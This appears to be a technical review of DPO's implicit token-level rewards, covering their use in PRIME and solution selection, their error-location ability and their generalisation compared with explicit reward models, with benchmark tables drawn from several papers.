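Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems. They then rated each solution by its lowest step score to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself. Average accuracy was 50.4% with DPO training and 48.4% with cross-entropy, compared with 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling. The cross-entropy version needed about one thirty-ninth of Math-Shepherd's computation. Adding step labels did not improve the results, though the labels were noisy.

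In a control experiment, choosing solutions by Llama's own log-probabilities, without any reward training, gave 45.8% accuracy. A single random solution was right 39.1% of the time on average, so more than half of the gain over random choice came without learning a reward.

The trained scorers were also poor at solving problems themselves. Llama's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO training and to 28.6% after cross-entropy training. A model that exactly optimized a reward of 1 for correct answers couldn't be less accurate than the reference model. The DPO model's token scores therefore weren't the optimal advantages for correctness, although they helped to choose among solutions.

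### PRIME

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) uses these scores during reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, starts the policy and the scoring model from the same checkpoint, which also serves as the reference. At each step, the policy writes four solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the scoring model trains on the results with the cross-entropy loss. Each token's advantage combines the checked outcome with the sum of the scores for that token and all later ones.

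With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRIME matched the training reward of outcome-only learning in 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME still reached the same reward about twice as fast. After 240 steps, average accuracy on seven maths and coding benchmarks was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% without token scores. Updating the scoring model helped, because a frozen one became less accurate as the policy changed.

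Cui and colleagues conclude that the scores work better as rewards than as values, since using the running total as a baseline gave worse results. But the two versions are closer than the names suggest. Without discounting, the current and later scores add up to

h − (running total before the token).

Both versions subtract the same running total, and the "reward" version also adds h, the score of the whole solution. The baseline version subtracts log-odds from an outcome between 0 and 1, and this mismatch in scale may explain its poor results. The experiment doesn't show that token scores are rewards in the derivation's sense.

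PRIME's formula also subtracts the average token score of the other solutions from every token before adding up. If that average is positive, each extra token takes that amount off the total, whatever the token's own score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another weakness of sums: errors accumulate, and the policy can exploit steps with wrongly high scores. The PURE method uses the lowest step score instead.

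### Do the scores locate errors?

The early evidence consisted of examples. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. A Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO gave the wrong tokens low scores, and the other scores barely changed. In a less encouraging example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave low scores to a few wrong tokens, such as an incorrect number, but gave nearly uniform scores to the rest and missed subtler differences.

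*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) found that adding a user's details to the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B mainly changed the probabilities of the relevant tokens. This result supports comparing two sets of token probabilities, but the difference between them came from prompting, not preference training.

ProcessBench, a more systematic test, asks a model to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. Tests stop at the first error because it can be unclear what counts as a correct step after that (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. The table gives results from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) for an easy set of problems and a hard set, along with the average over all four sets.

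| Model | GSM8K (easy) | Omni-MATH (hard) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, DPO, 8B | 72.1 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy, 8B | 67.6 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Nikulkov's explicit reward model, 8B | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Process reward model with step labels, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Nikulkov's model also learns only from final answers, but it is trained to predict the final score at every token. It performs only slightly better than implicit rewards. The 72B model is far better, though it is nine times as large and was trained with step labels.

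Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, report lower F1 scores for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 27.8 with DPO and 25.4 with cross-entropy. They attribute this to the training loss, which constrains only the total and leaves its division among tokens "weakly identified", as in the example where the exclamation mark lost its credit. They instead train the running total, divided by the number of tokens, to predict the final outcome at every point in a solution, which raised F1 to 39.1. Reinforcement learning reached an average accuracy of 16.3% with the new token scores and 14.0% with DPO's.

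Running totals of token-level scores carry information about value. When Nikulkov cut responses in general preference data in half, DPO's implicit reward was higher for the response preferred at full length in 74–80% of pairs. The figure for ordinary reward models was only 48–60%, because their training uses only the output at the last token.

However, even an accurate value doesn't measure whether a step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that when steps are labelled using sampled continuations, a wrong step can score well if the model later corrects it, and a correct step can score badly if the model later fails.

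Length distorts the running totals too. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked them over 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B wrote to one competition problem. The totals rose with the number of tokens, so longer solutions tended to score higher, even though wrong solutions are usually longer. If the model scored its own solutions, as seems likely, some of this rise is unavoidable, because each token then adds on average β times the KL divergence at that point, which is never negative. Open-Reasoner-Zero was also trained without a KL penalty, so the derivation gives no reason to read its log-ratios as rewards.

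The scores also depend on when training stops. *Se-DPO* (2026) compared token scores during a training run with those at the end. The ranking of tokens by the size of their scores moved steadily closer to the final ranking, but the top 20% of tokens overlapped only partly with the final top 20%, so stopping the run earlier would have picked out some different tokens as the most important.

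## How good is the implicit reward as a reward model?

An implicit reward usually ranks new responses less accurately than an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, especially when the new responses express familiar content in different words. The implicit reward has been more accurate in some tests on mathematics and code.

In theory, both types of reward model learn the same preferences if labels are unlimited and the model is unrestricted. In practice, both can fit their training pairs almost perfectly, but those pairs cover few of the possible responses, so the scores of all other responses depend on how each type generalises.

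Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the reward, not the trained model's own probability, is higher for the chosen response.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of the two types of reward model in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both types from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, using UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on pairs from five others. The table averages results over the nine combinations of base model and training data.

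| Reward model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

On familiar data the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, which is close to chance. On other datasets it won more than 90%, and the implicit reward fell short by at most 7 percentage points.

Other datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so the team also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

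*RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark, found a similar gap in newer models. For each task, it has four responses in different styles and prompts that each make one style the right choice. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family scored the right response higher in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model built on the same base.

Im and colleagues measured only implicit rewards. After DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranked 74.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, 68.2% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 59.6% of HH-RLHF pairs. Differences between the datasets probably account for much of this drop, because the accuracy of an explicit Gemma 2B reward model trained on UltraFeedback in the 2024 comparison also fell, from 77.7% to 58.0% on HH-RLHF.

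### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and three random seeds for each model. They then used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning.

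The table gives each type's average accuracy and the share of the 18 comparisons it won. The rest were ties, in which the two accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit wins | Implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100% | 0% |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72% | 11% |
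| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89% | 0% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22% | 78% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39% | 39% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0% | 72% |

Unlike Lin and colleagues, they found a large gap even on unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. Their explanation is that held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words, as paraphrases do. The amount of data may also matter, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, and Shi and colleagues had found that implicit rewards fall further behind when comparisons are scarce.

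Implicit models were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrases, but paraphrasing lowered both types' accuracy by about the same amount, 6.7 points for implicit models and 6.5 for explicit ones. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the team trained both types on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Both reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which come from a different source, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

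### Why can a paraphrase lose reward?

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by calculating how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training pair. They hold the network's hidden representations fixed and train only its last layer.

An explicit model computes a response's score as the inner product of a trained vector u and the hidden representation h of the prompt and the complete response. A training step moves u towards h(chosen) − h(rejected), so the score of a new response changes in proportion to

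h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

The words of the new response matter only through h(new). If the language model represents "yes" and "certainly" similarly, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

An implicit reward depends instead on the probability of each token in the response, and each token has its own vector in the last layer. The change in a new response's score is a sum over all pairs of a token in the new response and a token in a training response. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

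ρ = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s.

Here p is the probability of the new token at the training token's position, q is the probability of the training token at the new token's position, and s is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the product of that token's probabilities at the two positions. Terms from the chosen response are added, and those from the rejected response are subtracted.

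If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive. If they differ but each would fit in the other's place, as synonyms would, p and q are large and ρ is usually negative. Raising the probability of one synonym can therefore lower the probability of the other.

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, and the training pair marks "yes" as chosen and "no" as rejected. For the explicit model, let the hidden representation be a single number that measures agreement, equal to 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". The table gives the relative changes after one training step, which are comparable only within a column.

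| Answer | Initial probability | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| "certainly" | 0.4 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| "nope" | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| "no" | 0.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

The explicit model now scores "certainly" above "nope". The implicit rewards of the two words have fallen by exactly the same amount, so the implicit reward still doesn't rank one above the other. More training doesn't help, because it changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". Razin and colleagues prove a general result for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations: the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on tokens that never appeared as training responses. The explicit model can generalise to those tokens if its hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

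With longer responses, the implicit reward model's accuracy can fall below 50%. The team trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agreed, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both types of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%.

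The wording probably contributed to this extreme result. Both reworded chosen responses begin with "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training responses also begin with "My", so training directly lowered the probability of that first word. The result still shows reliance on individual tokens, but a different rewording might not have caused a complete reversal.

All the layers were trained in the main experiments, so the calculation explains those results only approximately. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the explicit model's advantage, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An implicit reward depends on the hidden states throughout a response, whereas an explicit model normally uses only the last one. The advantage remained when the explicit model used the average of all the hidden states. It also remained when the implicit model was trained without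 a reference model.

A third type of reward model supports the token-based explanation. Its reward is the probability that the language model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether a response is correct. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every response. These models, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 71.4% on unaltered pairs and 66.7% on paraphrases, much closer to the explicit models than to the implicit ones.

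### Must an implicit reward model learn to generate good answers?

Earlier papers had suggested a different reason why implicit rewards do worse. An implicit reward comes from a model that must also learn to write responses, and writing a correct answer is often harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues reject this because an implicit reward measures a change from the reference model. To score correct answers higher than incorrect ones by δ, the trained model needs to multiply their total probability by at most

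exp(δ/β).

If δ is 5β, this factor is about 148. A reference model that writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts could then learn to check answers perfectly while still writing a correct one only about once in 7 billion attempts. The same property allows the implicit reward to rank two responses correctly even when the model gives the worse one a higher probability.

They tested the argument on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of ten points. On 200 new pairs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit model was 98.0% accurate. The implicit model produced no valid routes when prompted to write one for each training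 and test network.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to check answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing answers may still help explain why models trained with RLHF write better responses than models trained with DPO. That is a separate question from how accurately the two rewards rank responses.

### Are implicit rewards better on unfamiliar subjects?

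The implicit models' lead on mathematics and code is harder to explain. Razin and colleagues predicted only that explicit models would have no clear advantage there, and left the cause of the lead to future work. The implicit models' sensitivity to individual tokens may help them with code, since many of RewardBench's code pairs differ in only one or two tokens.

The lead also depends on the training data. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning section, which combines mathematics and code.

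| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 70.3% | 65.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 83.0% | 71.7% |

When trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was clearly better, but Razin and colleagues found the opposite with the same dataset. The implicit rewards did fairly well in both studies, but the explicit models did much worse in the later one, scoring only 51.3% on mathematics. Its training set of 2,000 pairs may have been too small for explicit models to learn anything that transfers to mathematics, but this is a guess because the studies also used different base models and settings.

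Equal accuracy on an unfamiliar subject can also mean that both types of reward model failed. After training on RewardMATH, explicit and implicit models scored between 43% and 49% on all four versions of UltraFeedback, no better than guessing. On code, however, the implicit models scored higher, 74.0% to 60.4%.

### Selecting training data by implicit reward

An imperfect implicit reward can still help a developer choose which preference pairs to train on. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing DPO model and its reference model to compute each pair's reward gap, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and train a different model on them. They reason that the DPO gradient gives these pairs the most weight.

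The table compares this selection with a random 10% and with the full dataset. The DPO columns give Tulu 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the reward model columns give the RewardBench accuracy of an explicit Gemma 2 2B model.

| Dataset | DPO: selected | DPO: random | DPO: all | Reward model: selected | Reward model: random | Reward model: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
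| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Training on the selected pairs always gave better results than training on random ones. DPO did at least as well with the selected pairs as with the full dataset. Reward models did slightly worse with them than with the full data on three of the four datasets.

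The method may work for a different reason than the one given. Qi and colleagues justify it for pairs with positive gaps, where a small gap means that the implicit reward barely separates the two responses. But they rank by the signed gap, so the pairs that the implicit reward misorders most strongly come first. If the scoring model misorders more than 10% of the pairs, as the implicit rewards did in every UltraFeedback test above, all the selected pairs have negative gaps. Their labels then contradict the implicit reward and could be either informative corrections or mistakes. The main comparison doesn't include selection by an explicit model's gaps, so it doesn't show that the implicit reward is better for this purpose.

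### What accuracy does not measure

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a model can be perfectly accurate and still get the size of every preference wrong. The size matters in reinforcement learning because the policy has little to learn from if a reward model gives all of a prompt's responses nearly the same score.

Razin and colleagues therefore also measured the average absolute gap between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores in the test set. On UltraFeedback it was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. They consider this another advantage of explicit models, but the measure counts wide gaps in the wrong direction as well as the right one, and it changes when a constant is added to all the rewards for one prompt. If two prompts each have one response that scores 0 and one that scores 1, the measure is 2. Adding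 10 to both scores for one prompt reduces it to 0.2, although every preference is unchanged.

Accuracy on pairs also poorly predicts how well a model chooses among several candidates. *RMGAP* tested models on picking the best of four responses, and its two DPO models were right only 30–31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best explicit reward model was right on 70% of pairs but picked the best of four only 49% of the time.

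A more accurate implicit reward also doesn't always come with better writing. Im and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with two variants of DPO that discourage lowering the probability of chosen responses. One adds an ordinary supervised loss, and the other, DPOP, adds a penalty when that probability falls. The first variant's implicit reward was only 53.2% accurate on UltraFeedback, compared with 72.7% for DPOP, but its model had the higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (20.1% against 18.2%).

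A reward model also has to stay accurate while another model trains against it. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that explicit reward models help RLHF with this because they can generalise to responses the policy generates during training. It reports a comparison in which PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. But the two methods differ in more than their reward models, so the comparison can't isolate the reward model's effect.

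Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the reward model. They started with a Gemma 2B model trained with DPO, had it write eight responses to each new prompt, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as a new preference pair. After two more rounds of DPO training, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.
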